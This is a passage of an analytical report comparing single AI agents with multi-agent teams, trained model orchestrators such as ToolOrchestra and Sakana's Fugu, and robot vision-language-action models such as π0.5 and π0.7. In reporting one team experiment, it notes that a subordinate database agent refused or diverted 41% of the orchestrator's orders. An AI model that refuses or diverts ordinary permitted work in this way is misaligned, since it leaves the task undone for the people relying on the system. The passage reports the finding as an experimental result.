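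The team did much worse than the single agent, with a weighted mean effect of −28 points (95% confidence interval −44 to −12). It scored lower in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and business that passed the basic technical checks, and tied in the other. Gemini 3 Flash fell the most, scoring 91.3% on telecom alone and 10.7% as a team.

Nearly three quarters of the average loss came from conversations in which the team ran out of tokens. The extra agents also did little to prevent wrongful changes to the database, though preventing them would be the best reason to use a team. Such changes spoiled 55 of 1,950 single-agent conversations and 43 of 1,950 team conversations, a difference that could easily be chance. The number of conversations that failed because the agent didn't make a necessary change rose from 126 with a single agent to 268 with a team.

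In two of the 13 combinations, the single agent scored clearly below 45%, so the rule predicted that a team would do better. Instead, the team scored 13 points lower than the single agent in one and 22 points lower in the other. Without the token limit, the first team still scored 10 points lower, and the second matched the single agent but wrote 5.5 times as many tokens. The rule correctly predicted that the team would do worse in all ten combinations where the single agent scored clearly above 45%, but so would a simpler rule that the single agent always does better.

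### A planner that could not see the tools

The experiment's main flaw is that only the database agent, not the orchestrator, had the tool schemas, which list each tool's exact name and the inputs it accepts. In the parcel example, this would be like asking the language model to order a refund without telling it the payment program's name or whether the program needs an order number.

The orchestrator gave 2,744 orders to change a database or device, and the database agent carried out only 25% of them exactly as written. Another 13% named a tool that did not exist, 19% used the wrong input names, and the database agent refused or diverted 41%. The registered plan called for a repair and a new run if fewer than 90% of orders went through as written. Yang and Shi built a repair that showed the orchestrator the schemas, and the share carried out as written rose to 72% in a small trial, but they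 did not repeat the main experiment.

The experiment also included a single agent that could see the schemas and went through the same cycle of planning and reviewing. On telecom with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, it scored 36%, compared with 34% for the ordinary single agent and 12% for the team. Planning and reviewing therefore did not cause the loss there. Either dividing the work or hiding the schemas may have caused it, and the experiment cannot separate the two. The 28-point loss is good evidence against this particular team, but it probably overstates what a well-built one would lose.

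The results also depend on the simulated customer. When Yang and Shi switched to the benchmark's default simulator, the GPT-5-nano team went from tying the single agent on airline tasks to beating it by 10 points. This was the only clear gain for a team among the study's many comparisons.

### Whether better models need teams less

A forecast for 2030 depends on how the value of a team changes as models improve. Simply plotting the team's gain against the single agent's score would be misleading, because the gain is calculated by subtracting that same score from the team's. If a single agent gets lucky on a test, its score goes up and the team's apparent gain goes down. Teams will then seem to help weak agents more, even if they don't.

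For each business, Yang and Shi avoided this by measuring the models' capability on the other two. The resulting slope was −0.41, so a model that is 10 points more capable would lose about 4 points more by working as a team. But the confidence interval runs from −1.51 to +0.68, so that model could lose anywhere from 15 points more to 7 points less.

The slope remained uncertain because it was estimated from only 12 combinations, and some models did unexpectedly well or badly on one kind of business. The results varied around the fitted line 18.6 times as much as the random choice of tasks could explain. Getting a clearer answer would require testing more models and more kinds of work, especially work that single agents still do badly. Running more conversations with the same models would not have helped much.

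### Buying results with more tokens

Reports from industry are more favourable to teams. The best-known report is about the multi-agent research system that the AI company Anthropic described in 2025. Yang and Shi cite it as an example of large reported gains that required many times as many tokens. Kim and colleagues quote Anthropic's figure as 15 times more tokens but don't give the baseline.

Even if the gain is real, it may not come from coordination, because a single agent with a much larger budget might improve too. Studies that account for cost tend to find smaller benefits. According to Yang and Shi, Jwalapuram and colleagues found in 2026 that automatically designed teams mostly did worse than a simple vote among five answers from one model, and cost up to ten times as much. In the experiments accompanying their theorem, Tran and Kiela found that a single agent was best or tied at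 every thinking budget except the smallest.

Research nonetheless suits parallel agents, since several can read different sources at once. In Kim and colleagues' tests of newer models on BrowseComp-Plus, Gemini 3 Pro scored 36% alone and 50% in its best team, and Gemini 3 Flash rose from 34% to 48%. GPT-5.2 scored 45% alone and gained only 3 points. Picking the best of four team designs after seeing the scores inflates the teams' results somewhat, but probably not by 14 points. Strong models showed no comparable gain in coding. On SWE-bench Verified, Gemini 3 Flash scored 80% alone, and its best team scored the same.

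Costs also rise faster than the number of agents. Kim and colleagues fitted the number of reasoning turns, T, to the number of agents, n, as

T = 2.72(n + 0.5)^1.724.

The formula gives about 157 turns for ten agents, while a single agent averaged 7.2. The ten-agent figure is extrapolated from much smaller teams, and a designer can avoid part of the growth in turns by having agents communicate only with an orchestrator. Customers may also pay more for a faster answer. Kim and colleagues name speed as a reason to run agents in parallel but leave it to later work.

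### One agent with a library of skills

A single agent may provide some of the benefits of a team. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (Li, 2026) replaced the members of a team with skills used by a single agent. A skill is written instructions for one kind of work, with a short description that helps the model decide when to use it. On school mathematics problems, for example, the team had one agent to break the problem down, another to solve it and a third to check the solution. The single agent did all three in one response, under separate headings.

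| Task | Team accuracy | Single agent accuracy | Reduction in tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| School mathematics | 94% | 92% | 56% |
| Short programs | 100% | 100% | 47% |
| Questions needing several facts | 84% | 88% | 58% |

On average, the single agent used 54% fewer tokens and took half as long, mainly because it did not have to reread the task and earlier work for each role. The programming result is weak evidence, since Li checked only whether the code was valid Python syntax, not whether it worked correctly. All three tasks are also much easier than most work a firm would give an agent.

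A single agent has more trouble picking the right skill as its library of skills grows. Li tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on artificial libraries of 5 to 200 skills. Both chose correctly more than 90% of the time with up to 20 skills. Accuracy fell steadily beyond 30 skills and was about 20% at 200. In the fitted curves, accuracy drops to half its maximum at 84 skills for GPT-4o and 92 for GPT-4o-mini.

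Similar skill descriptions caused many of the errors. With 20 clearly different skills, both models always chose correctly, but adding one similar competitor for each skill cut accuracy by 7–30%. A shop's agent might likewise confuse "refund the customer" with "credit the customer's account" but easily tell either from "print a return label".

Accuracy on large libraries improved when the model first chose a group of skills and then a skill within it. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from about 45% to about 85%, and GPT-4o's from about 63% to 72%. Li suggests that teams with specialised routers may do better when libraries are very large. But one model can choose from grouped skills, so a large library does not by itself require several agents. The thresholds come from two old models, and a newer one may handle many more skills.

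### Copies of one model

In the main experiments of all three papers, every agent in a team is a copy of the same model. The teams are therefore not ensembles, and the results measure the value of coordination without specialisation. Kim and colleagues also tested a few teams of mixed models, but these were all general language models, and the task was still web research.

For work done entirely in software, the results support the rival view. In these tests, one general model with tools and a small library of skills matches or beats a team on much of the work, usually at lower cost. The exceptions are mostly tasks that divide into independent parts, and even there the team can consist of copies of the general model rather than the separately trained specialists in the forecast.

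The results apply much less to systems that include a robot. One of Li's conditions for replacing a team with one agent is that all the agents use the same underlying model. A language model's skill for picking up the lamp would still have to call a vision-language-action model, so the system would remain an ensemble.

An ensemble can still have the coordination problems seen in these experiments. A language model that plans for a robot arm needs information about what the arm can lift and reach, just as Yang and Shi's orchestrator needed information about which tools existed.

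Returning the lamp is also more like PlanCraft than financial analysis, because the arm cannot sort the lamp until the vision model has inspected it. Little of the work can happen in parallel, so the motor network's skill would have to make up for the overhead of the handovers.

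## Benchmark tests of models trained to direct other models

The teams in those experiments divided their work according to a plan that researchers had written in advance. Several groups have instead trained a language model to divide the work among a pool of different models. These systems are closer to the ensembles in the forecast, because developers trained the models in the pool separately. But they still act only in software, and most of the pools consist almost entirely of language models.

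### How the training works

In *ToolOrchestra*, Su, Diao and colleagues (2025) started from Qwen3-8B, an open language model that is small by current standards, with 8 billion parameters. The model could call web search, a code interpreter, models specialised in mathematics or programming, and large general models such as GPT-5. The researchers listed each tool and model in the same format, with a name, a description and the inputs it accepts. For each model's description, they ran the model on ten training tasks and had another language model write a summary based on its successes and failures.

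The orchestrator writes out some reasoning about a question, picks a tool or model, sends it a request and adds the reply to its running record. It repeats this until it has an answer or reaches 50 turns. For a question about a chemical reaction, it might search for the reaction's conditions, send the arithmetic to a mathematics model and have GPT-5 check the result.

The orchestrator learns when to do each of these things through reinforcement learning. It attempts the same task several times, and a program scores each attempt. Attempts with a wrong answer score zero, and those with a right answer score higher if they cost less, took less time and used the tools the user prefers. Training then makes the choices in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely.

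Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *xRouter*, use a simpler reward:

R = S × (K − λC),

where S is 1 for success and 0 for failure, K is a fixed bonus, C is the cost of all the calls, and λ sets how heavily cost counts. Suppose that K is 3 and λ is 2, and that the router tries a problem three times. One attempt fails, one succeeds at a cost of 0.5, and one succeeds at a cost of 0.1. The rewards are 0, 2.0 and 2.8, with an average of 1.6, so even the expensive success becomes more likely. If the first attempt had also succeeded at a cost of 0.1, the average would be about 2.5, and the expensive success would become less likely. Cost therefore matters mainly on problems that the router already gets right.

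Subtracting the cost from a score for correctness would work less well, because when every attempt at a problem failed, the cheapest one would get the highest reward. The router would then learn to give up on hard problems.

Tasks with checkable answers are scarce, so Su and colleagues had language models invent databases, tools and user requests in ten fields, along with the correct actions for each request. They also varied the available tools and their prices between training tasks, so an orchestrator that had only learned to favour one tool would do badly.

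### ToolOrchestra's score and cost

The main test was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields. FRAMES tests factual reasoning, and τ²-Bench tests the use of tools in customer service. The cost and time in the table are averages per question over Humanity's Last Exam and FRAMES.

| System | Humanity's Last Exam | FRAMES | τ²-Bench | Cost | Minutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
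| GPT-5, no tools | 23.4% | 66.3% | – | 6.2¢ | 4.1 |
| GPT-5, search and code | 35.1% | 74.0% | 77.7% | 30.2¢ | 19.8 |
| GPT-5, also calling other models | 21.2% | 57.5% | 62.3% | 17.8¢ | 13.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, search and code | 19.8% | 63.5% | 46.0% | 76.2¢ | 32.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, also calling other models | 34.6% | 72.8% | 76.8% | 52.5¢ | 25.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained, also calling other models | 30.6% | 68.9% | 72.3% | 27.6¢ | 18.3 |
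| Trained orchestrator | 37.1% | 76.3% | 80.2% | 9.2¢ | 8.2 |

The trained orchestrator scored two points higher than GPT-5 on Humanity's Last Exam, at less than a third of the cost.

Most of the accuracy came from access to other models. With only search and code, Qwen3-8B scored 4.7% on the exam. Letting it call other models raised that to 30.6%, before any training to direct them. Training then added 6.5 percentage points and cut the cost by two thirds.

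GPT-5 did much worse when it could call other models, because it passed most of the work to the weaker GPT-5-mini. Untrained Qwen3-8B relied heavily on GPT-5, which helped its score but was expensive. Being good at answering questions evidently doesn't always make a model good at choosing which other models to call.

The customer-service result is less certain. OpenAI reported a score of 84.2% for GPT-5 on τ²-Bench, but Su and colleagues could reproduce only 77.7%. Their orchestrator beat only the lower figure.

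The orchestrator also took the exam with a pool of models it had not used in training, which included Claude Opus 4.1 but not GPT-5. Its score fell from 37.1% to 22.0%, still about two points above Opus 4.1 with search and code, at less than half the cost. Its skill at directing models carried over to the new pool, but it again scored only slightly higher than the leading general model it could call.

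### Where the training goes wrong

*SkillOrchestra* (2026) found that Router-R1, an earlier router trained by reinforcement learning, sent 98% of its calls to one large model, Llama-3.1-70B. This probably happens because a strong model succeeds most often early in training, so training rewards calls to it and the router tries the alternatives less and less.

Router-R1 averaged 41.6% on seven sets of factual questions, while sending every question straight to the largest model scored 33.8%. Router-R1 hardly used the other models, so most of its gain must have come from something else, such as breaking questions into parts and asking several times, which a single agent can also do.

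*SkillOrchestra* replaces this kind of training with record-keeping. It compares successful and failed attempts at the same question, and a language model identifies the skill that made the difference. The system counts how often each model succeeds at that skill. At every step, it identifies the skills the task needs and picks the model with the best record on them, after a deduction for cost. On the factual questions, this raised the average to 47.4% and lowered the cost. Across the wider tests, only 15% of calls went to Llama-3.1-70B.

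On FRAMES, *SkillOrchestra* scored 84.3% at a total cost of $72.70, while ToolOrchestra's trained orchestrator scored 76.3% at $92.70. Learning the records also cost about 1/300 as much as training that orchestrator. If this result holds elsewhere, good coordination does not need a specially trained model, which would make ensembles easier to build.

Qian and colleagues report that their router mostly learned to read the question, pick a model and format the reply. They had hoped that it would switch models in response to intermediate results, or have several models refine an answer. They attribute the shortfall to training that rewards safe habits and explores too little. Their setup may also have contributed, since it limited the router to three turns and, to control costs, disabled calls to several models at once and long chains of calls.

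The choice of starting model also had unexpected effects. Qwen2.5 worked as a router with 7 billion parameters but not with 3 billion. The newer Qwen3-4B was hard to train because it kept working out answers itself instead of calling another model. A model that performs better on its own may therefore be worse at directing other models.

Their headline saving also depends on which model xRouter is compared with. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, one version of xRouter scored 83% at about 0.32 cents a question, while GPT-5 in the router's place scored 84% at about 2.9 cents. But GPT-5-nano, a small model not trained as a router, scored 82% at about 0.18 cents. OpenAI's models tended to answer directly when used as routers, so the comparison with GPT-5-nano is close to one between an ensemble and a single cheap model. Qian and colleagues conclude that for many uses, the savings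 may not justify the extra engineering.

A router also learns badly if the checker that scores its attempts is wrong. *ORACLE* (Raj, Kundu and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker built for software repairs that marked every customer-service task as a failure because none produced a repair. Its system first identifies the kind of task and then picks a suitable checker. The selector learns from the results which model to use, without retraining the models themselves.

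On a mixture of software repairs and command-line tasks, the smaller of ORACLE's two models solved 20% at 12.7 cents per task, and the larger solved 52% at 23.5 cents. Splitting the tasks evenly between them at random would solve about 36% at the midpoint cost. ORACLE solved 6.4 percentage points more than the random split would (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 12.5), but about ten points less than the larger model alone.

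Raj and colleagues measured this gain on the eighth pass through the same tasks. On a single pass, with less information about each task, ORACLE did no better than random mixing. A returns desk rarely handles the same case eight times, so the single-pass result is more relevant to new work. A firm whose cases repeat closely might do better.

### Sakana's Fugu

In June 2026, the Japanese company Sakana AI released Fugu, a commercial product built on a model trained to direct other models. The launch announcement, *Sakana Fugu*, describes a language model that either answers a request itself or assembles a team of other models. It can also call copies of itself. The customer sends one request and receives one answer, as with an ordinary model.

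Fugu builds on two of the company's research projects. Trinity produces a coordinator by evolution, repeatedly varying a system and keeping the versions that score best. Conductor trains a model to direct others through instructions in ordinary language. According to the *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026), a Fugu model selects workers, assigns each a role, and determines how to combine or check their outputs and when to write the final answer. The faster version adapts Trinity to long conversations in which response time matters. Fugu Ultra takes longer because it draws on a larger pool of workers and does more to coordinate them.

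Fugu's model pool includes Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and open models that Sakana AI has not named, according to *Fugu Blends Models Task by Task*. The company also has not disclosed its orchestration recipes, training data, architectures or model sizes. Outsiders can buy and test Fugu, but they can't rebuild it to find out which part produces the gain.

Lushbinary's *Fugu Ultra Benchmarks Explained* lists Fugu Ultra's main published scores as 73.7% on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering; 82.1% on TerminalBench 2.1, which uses typed computer commands; and 95.5% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of advanced science questions. Lushbinary, which sells AI services, notes that these scores come from Fugu Ultra's vendor and advises buyers to run their own tests.

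In the launch comparison, Sakana AI ran the Fugu tests itself but took every other model's scores from the company that made it. Companies choose their own harnesses and settings, so a gap of a few points may reflect those choices, which could favour either side. For Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos Preview, Sakana AI used the higher of the two models' scores on each benchmark, which makes the comparison harder for Fugu.

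OpenAI estimated in a July 2026 audit that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's public tasks are broken. If every broken task rejected correct solutions, a perfect programmer would score only about 70% on the public tasks, less than Fugu Ultra's reported 73.7%. So either some broken tasks have tests that are too lenient, or a system can sometimes pass a faulty test, or the estimate does not apply to the tasks that Sakana AI used. In each case, 73.7% is a poor estimate of the share of real software work that Fugu can do, and a lead of one or two points on this benchmark is weak evidence that one system is better than another.

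Close to 500 people tried Fugu before the launch. One engineer reported that it found more than twenty problems in a code review where other tools found about three. Some of these may have been false alarms, and the company's account does not give the number of real faults.

### Whether the lead outlasts one generation of models

An earlier version of Fugu gives some idea of how much the orchestrator adds. When Sakana AI announced a test version in April 2026, it published these scores:

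| Benchmark | Gemini 3.1 | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Fugu Mini | Fugu Ultra |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPQA-Diamond | 94.4% | 90.9% | 92.7% | 92.4% | 95.1% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 90.3% | 92.1% | 92.4% | 90.4% | 93.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 48.4% | 51.2% | 53.4% | 51.3% | 54.2% |

Fugu Ultra beat the best single model on all three benchmarks, but by less than one point each time. GPQA-Diamond has only 198 questions, so Fugu Ultra's lead there is one or two questions. Fugu Mini scored below Opus 4.6 on all three. The best single model was Gemini on science and Opus on programming, so a customer with mixed work who did not know which to choose would gain slightly more than a point by using Fugu Ultra instead of Opus for everything.

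By June, Fugu Ultra's score on SWE-bench Pro had risen by 19.5 points. Most of the gain probably came from newer models in the pool, though retraining or a different test setup may have contributed. An advantage of 0.8 points is tiny compared with a change that large in about two months. If Sakana AI had not updated the April version, the next single models would probably have overtaken it immediately.

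Sakana AI says that it updates Fugu's pool of models and retrains its coordinators as new models appear, and that its published results date from June. Those results predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, so they don't show whether a current Fugu would beat either. Renewing the pool could keep an ensemble slightly ahead indefinitely, but only if its operator can buy access to the best models. Fable 5 and Mythos Preview were not in Fugu's pool at launch because they were not publicly accessible. When a developer keeps its best model to itself, only that developer can build an ensemble around it.

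*SkillOrchestra* compared ToolOrchestra's trained orchestrator with newer models on the FRAMES benchmark. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, used as orchestrators without special training, scored 77.9% and 78.9%, just above the trained orchestrator's 76.3%. But they cost $758 and $1,729, compared with $92.70. The trained model had lost its lead in accuracy but was still much cheaper. For a firm with thousands of routine cases, the lower cost could matter more than about two points of accuracy.

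Sakana AI also argues that ensembles make customers less dependent on any one model. It says export controls on Anthropic's models could suddenly cut off customers' access, and that Fugu can replace a missing model with another. This is a good reason to buy an ensemble even if it scores no higher than a single model. However, the replacement must be of similar quality, so the argument is weaker when the models in the pool are more specialised.

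### How specialised the models are

In February 2026, Perplexity launched Perplexity Computer, a product with 19 models, because it believes models are specialising. The number of models is evidence of the company's confidence, but it does not show that a typical task benefits from more than a few.

Firms buy from several suppliers. Raj and colleagues cite a report by the monitoring company Datadog that over 70% of organisations use three or more models. Those models may serve different departments and never work on the same task, so the figure is weak evidence that organisations use ensembles.

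General language models have different strengths. In an example from Raj and colleagues, Qwen3.6-27B led the much larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B by 6.8 points on command-line tasks but trailed it by 4.7 points on Humanity's Last Exam. Fugu's April comparison had gaps of a similar size. A router can use such differences only if it identifies them in advance. Qian and colleagues found that a larger pool of models did not reliably improve results, and suggest that a few models from one family may work better than a varied collection.

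Orchestration can help more when the pool consists of small models trained for different kinds of images. In *MAESTRO*, Wu, Zhai and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter orchestrator to direct five models of 4 to 9 billion parameters, including one for charts and one for medical images. The orchestrator chose a model and a skill for it to use, such as counting objects or solving a geometry problem. The reward was 1 for a correct answer, with a penalty for badly formatted attempts, and did not account for cost.

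Across ten benchmarks, the ensemble averaged 70.1%, compared with 69.3% for GPT-5 and 68.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The untrained version averaged only 52.7%, so training accounted for much more of the result than in ToolOrchestra. Of these systems, this one most clearly fits the forecast's definition of an ensemble, because some of its members were trained for different functions and none was a leading general model.

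The ensemble's average lead was small, but results varied widely between tasks. The ensemble beat GPT-5 by 15.5 points on VStar, which tests the perception of fine detail, and by 3.9 points on geometry. GPT-5 won by 9.4 points on earth science and by 18.1 points on MathVision, a set of difficult visual mathematics problems. The ensemble's specialist models led on tasks that depended on seeing accurately but fell behind GPT-5 on those that required long reasoning.

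Wu and colleagues then added two models and several skills without retraining the orchestrator. The enlarged system averaged 59.5% on four further benchmarks, including one about physical scenes, and beat every closed commercial model in the comparison. However, the first ensemble led GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro by averages of 0.8 and 1.4 points. Both models date from 2025, and the ensemble probably would not outperform the models that followed.

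## Robot models that turn images and instructions into movement

MAESTRO's specialists could read charts and medical images, but an ensemble that sorts returned lamps also needs a model that can move a robot arm. Developers now often use a vision-language-action model (VLA) for this. The forecast depends on how well these models generalise and whether they take over planning and perception from other parts of the system.

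### How π0.5 works

The robotics company Physical Intelligence released π0.5 in April 2025. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, used it to control wheeled robots with two arms and four cameras. The model has to set 18 or 19 numbers, covering the arm joints, grippers, body lift and wheels, 50 times a second. If someone tells the robot to put the dishes in the sink, it goes through these steps:

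1. An image encoder divides each camera image into patches and converts each patch into a list of numbers. The model converts the instruction and the robot's joint positions into the same form, so that one network can process everything as a single sequence.
2. The model writes the next subtask in words, such as "pick up the cup".
3. From the images, the joint positions and the subtask, it generates an action chunk, which is a short sequence of movements. At 50 commands a second, a chunk of 50 commands, the length used in the earlier model *π0* (2024), lasts one second.
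4. Simple motor controllers move the joints towards these targets. No other program plans a path or checks for collisions.
5. The cameras take new images and the model generates the next chunk. It chooses subtasks less often than movements.

Black and colleagues write the middle two steps as a product of probabilities. With o for the images and joint positions, g for the overall instruction, s for the subtask and a for the movements,

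P(a, s | o, g) = P(a | o, s) × P(s | o, g).

The movements depend on the subtask but not directly on the original instruction. If the model writes "pick up the cup" when the person asked for the plate, the step that generates movements cannot correct the mistake. A single model can therefore lose information when it passes text from one step to the next, although here the second step still has the camera images.

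### Flow matching

π0.5 first learns movements as tokens, like words, because training is faster that way. Generating them one at a time is too slow to control a robot, so the finished model uses a method called flow matching, which produces the whole chunk together.

In training, the developers take a movement a from a demonstration and mix it with random noise ω:

mixture = τa + (1 − τ)ω,

where τ is a number between 0 and 1. The network receives the mixture, τ and the robot's observations, and learns to predict the difference between the noise and the demonstrated movement. Suppose the demonstration turns a joint to 30 degrees, the noise is −10 degrees and τ is 0.25. The mixture is then 0.25 × 30 + 0.75 × (−10), or 0 degrees, and the correct prediction is the full 40 degrees from the noise to the movement.

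When the robot is working, the model starts from pure noise and takes ten steps, each covering a tenth of the predicted difference. If every prediction is right, the joint's target goes from −10 to −6, then to −2, and reaches 30 at the tenth step. The model does this for every joint and every moment in the chunk at once.

Flow matching works for tasks that people do in more than one way. If half the demonstrators grasp a cup from the left and half from the right, a network that predicts the average movement will drive the gripper into the cup. With flow matching, some random starting points lead to the left grasp and others to the right.

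### Slow reasoning and fast control

A large network takes time to run, and the robot's arm should keep moving while it does. Physical Intelligence trained its April 2026 model, *π0.7*, with simulated delays of up to 240 milliseconds, so the model learned to continue smoothly from a movement already under way (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026). The robot carries out 15 or 25 commands from each chunk of 50 before requesting a new chunk. At 50 commands a second, that is an update every 0.3 or 0.5 seconds.

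A robot can choose its next object less often than it adjusts its grip. NVIDIA's GR00T and Figure's Helix therefore combine a slow reasoning part and a fast control part in one trained system. Other developers train the parts separately. In *CLIFT* (2026), a Google VLA controls a humanoid robot by setting angles for its arms and hands and a speed and direction for its lower body. The VLA plans 1.6 seconds at a time, which is far too slow to stop a fall. A second network, trained by reinforcement learning, therefore keeps the robot balanced and turns the VLA's targets into commands for every joint.

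Counting separately trained networks with different functions gives different answers for these designs.

| System | Slower part | Faster part | Count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| π0.5 | Writes the subtask | Generates movements, for 50 commands a second | One model |
| GR00T N1 | Vision-language model | Action model, trained jointly with the slower part | One model |
| π0.7, full version | One network writes subtasks, and another draws the intended scene at least every 4 seconds | VLA, new chunk every 0.3 or 0.5 seconds | Three models |
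| Humanoid in *CLIFT* | VLA, new plan every 1.6 seconds | Balance and joint controller | Two models |

π0.5 and π0 do contain a smaller set of weights, called the action expert, that generates the movements. In *π0* it has 300 million of the model's 3.3 billion parameters. It works from the larger part's internal states and could not run without them, so it is no more a separate model than an expert in a mixture-of-experts network is.

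π0.7 is closer to an ensemble. The VLA has about 5 billion parameters. The network that writes subtasks has the same design but separate training for that job, and the one that draws scenes started as BAGEL, a 14-billion-parameter image model. In a year, Physical Intelligence went from one model that chose subtasks and movements to a system of three, which is some evidence for the forecast. But the VLA can also run without the other two, and Ai and colleagues trained it partly on pictures that the scene model had drawn. A customer could not easily swap in a competitor's scene model.

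Google DeepMind divides the work more clearly. In July 2026 it released Gemini Robotics 2, with one model for movement and another, Gemini Robotics ER 2, for planning and reasoning about physical spaces. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2*, each has "a specialist role", but they operate as one system. Google DeepMind (2026) offers the reasoning model to developers through its AI Studio and limits the movement model to early-access partners, so developers can use the reasoning model on its own. Google DeepMind (2026) also recommends adding a reasoning model as a layer of safety for a smaller movement model that runs on the robot itself. That would be a reason to keep two models even if one could do the whole job.

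### Models that predict the scene

A robot can also use a world model's predictions to compare actions before it tries them. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) describes a common design with four parts. An encoder compresses sensor data into a short list of numbers, and a memory keeps track of earlier observations and actions. A dynamics model predicts the next compressed state, and a decoder can turn that state back into an image. The system repeats this prediction to simulate a sequence of events. A robot at the returns desk could simulate lifting the lamp by its shade and by its base, then choose the grip that keeps the lamp upright.

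Oh calls this an explicit world model and distinguishes it from an implicit one, in which a network has learned regularities in the world but has no separate part that can be run as a simulator. An explicit model is easier to reuse because it doesn't have to relearn physics for each new task. What it has learned about falling lamps applies whether the goal is to repair the lamp or throw it away.

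π0.7 uses its world model to draw goals. Given the current camera images and a subtask such as "open the fridge door", the world model draws what each camera should show a few seconds later. The VLA then has to work out which movements lead from the present picture to the future one, which is easier than working from words alone. A sentence about a fridge door doesn't specify how to hold the handle, but a picture can.

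Ai and colleagues tested this by telling π0.7 to move food from a microwave to a fridge. Its training data included robots moving food from a fridge to a microwave but never the reverse, and it needed the pictures to succeed. The pictures also helped it fold laundry with an unfamiliar robot arm. On short new tasks such as wiping headphones, it did about equally well with words alone, so adding a second model helped with only some tasks.

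Other developers build image prediction into the motor model itself. *Event-Aligned Visual Action Reasoning for World Action Models* (2026) belongs to this line of research. *Fast-WAM* and *ImageWAM* (both 2026) question whether such models need to predict the future while the robot is working, and whether they need full video or only edited images. If most of the benefit of image prediction comes during training, one network could do the world model's job without generating images once trained, which would fit the rival view.

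### One general model against specialists

π0.7 offers a direct test of the rival view within robotics. Physical Intelligence had earlier trained separate versions of a previous model to make espresso, fold laundry and build boxes, using reinforcement learning to improve each one. Ai and colleagues compared these specialists with a single π0.7 that had no extra training for any one task. The general model had competitive success rates on all the tasks, and it completed more laundry and boxes per hour than the specialists.

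However, the general model had learned partly from recordings of the specialists' attempts, labeled for speed, quality and mistakes. When Ai and colleagues left out recordings of earlier models at work, performance fell on every task in the comparison. The result supports the view that a general model can take over specialists' work, but in this case someone had to build the specialists first. If that remains the most efficient way to teach a difficult skill, developers will keep building specialists even if the finished product is one model.

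Physical Intelligence still expects customers to specialise its models. In October 2026 it opened a trial service that lets firms upload their own data, fine-tune a model and run it on their robots.

π0.7 could also transfer a skill to a different robot. Ai and colleagues had collected laundry data on small, light arms but none on a pair of UR5e arms, which are longer and heavier. With help from the world model's pictures, π0.7 folded shirts on the UR5e in 80% of attempts. Ten experienced human operators, who were controlling that robot remotely and had never folded a shirt with it, succeeded 80.6% of the time. They also completed slightly more of the task on average, at 90.9% compared with 85.6%. The model even used a different grip from the one in its training data, approaching the cloth from straight above because this suits the larger arms.

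These figures come from the company's own tests, and the 80% is for one task. More generally, Ai and colleagues report that success is often above 90% on tasks in the training data and between 60% and 80% on new tasks or new combinations of task and robot. They say they can't be sure which tasks are really new because the data is so large and varied. A robot at a returns desk with the same success rate on unfamiliar objects would leave 20 to 40 of every 100 for a person to handle.

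Robots still need help with longer unfamiliar tasks. π0.7 can't cook a sweet potato in an air fryer when simply asked to, because the job takes up to five minutes and has several stages. A person can talk the robot through it with instructions such as "open the air fryer". Ai and colleagues then used the instructions from these sessions to train the network that writes subtasks. The resulting system did five new tasks by itself about as well as with live coaching, and nobody had to record new movements. This would make adding a task much cheaper for a firm, provided the movements resemble ones the model has already learned.

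### LIBERO-PRO

LIBERO is the usual simulated benchmark for comparing VLAs, and many score above 90% on it. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu et al., 2025) argues that these scores mostly reflect memorization. The test tasks have the same instructions, objects, goals and backgrounds as the training tasks, with only tiny changes in where the objects start, so a model can score well by replaying a movement it has learned.

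Zhou and colleagues checked this by altering a task in which the robot picks up a bottle of salad dressing and puts it in a basket. When they put a can of alphabet soup where the dressing had been, the robot picked up the soup. When they removed the dressing, the robot grasped at air. When they replaced the instruction with random letters, it picked up the dressing as usual. In another scene, a robot could put a bowl on the stove and could turn on the stove, but it failed when told to do both in one instruction.

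LIBERO-PRO systematically varies the objects' appearance, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the task itself and the surroundings, while keeping every task possible. Zhou and colleagues ran OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 with 50 attempts per task. The models nearly always failed when the objects' positions or the task changed. They did better when the wording or the objects' appearance changed, but Zhou and colleagues attribute much of this to the models ignoring those details.

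π0.5 had an average success rate of 12.8% in a later run by Galanti, Shah and Dao (2026), in *Addressing the Orchestration Gap in Generalist Robots via Physical Agency*. That average covers only moved objects and changed tasks, in three groups of LIBERO tasks.

| Group of tasks | Objects moved | Task changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Different objects | 17% | 1% |
| Different spatial arrangements | 20% | 1% |
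| Different goals | 38% | 0% |

The 12.8% therefore averages two different results. π0.5 succeeded a quarter of the time when the objects moved, while π0 never did, so the newer model had learned something about locating objects. Attempts almost always failed when the task changed. The average would have been higher if it had included the easier kinds of change.

Galanti and colleagues used a version of π0.5 fine-tuned on LIBERO, and they suggest that this training made it overfit, so the score is a poor estimate of how the original π0.5 behaves in a kitchen. It is more useful as a warning to firms that plan to fine-tune a general model on recordings from one workplace. If the lamp is in the same spot on the desk in every recording, the arm may learn to reach for that spot instead of the lamp.

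A low score after a change can also mean that the model was weak to begin with. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) accounts for this by measuring how far each model's score drops from its score on the unaltered tasks, using the same harness.

### A test on a real arm

Galanti and colleagues also tested π0.5 outside simulation, on a Franka robot arm at a table. They used a different version, prepared for that kind of robot, and gave it 30 tasks, with five attempts at each. They passed each instruction to the model as a single command.

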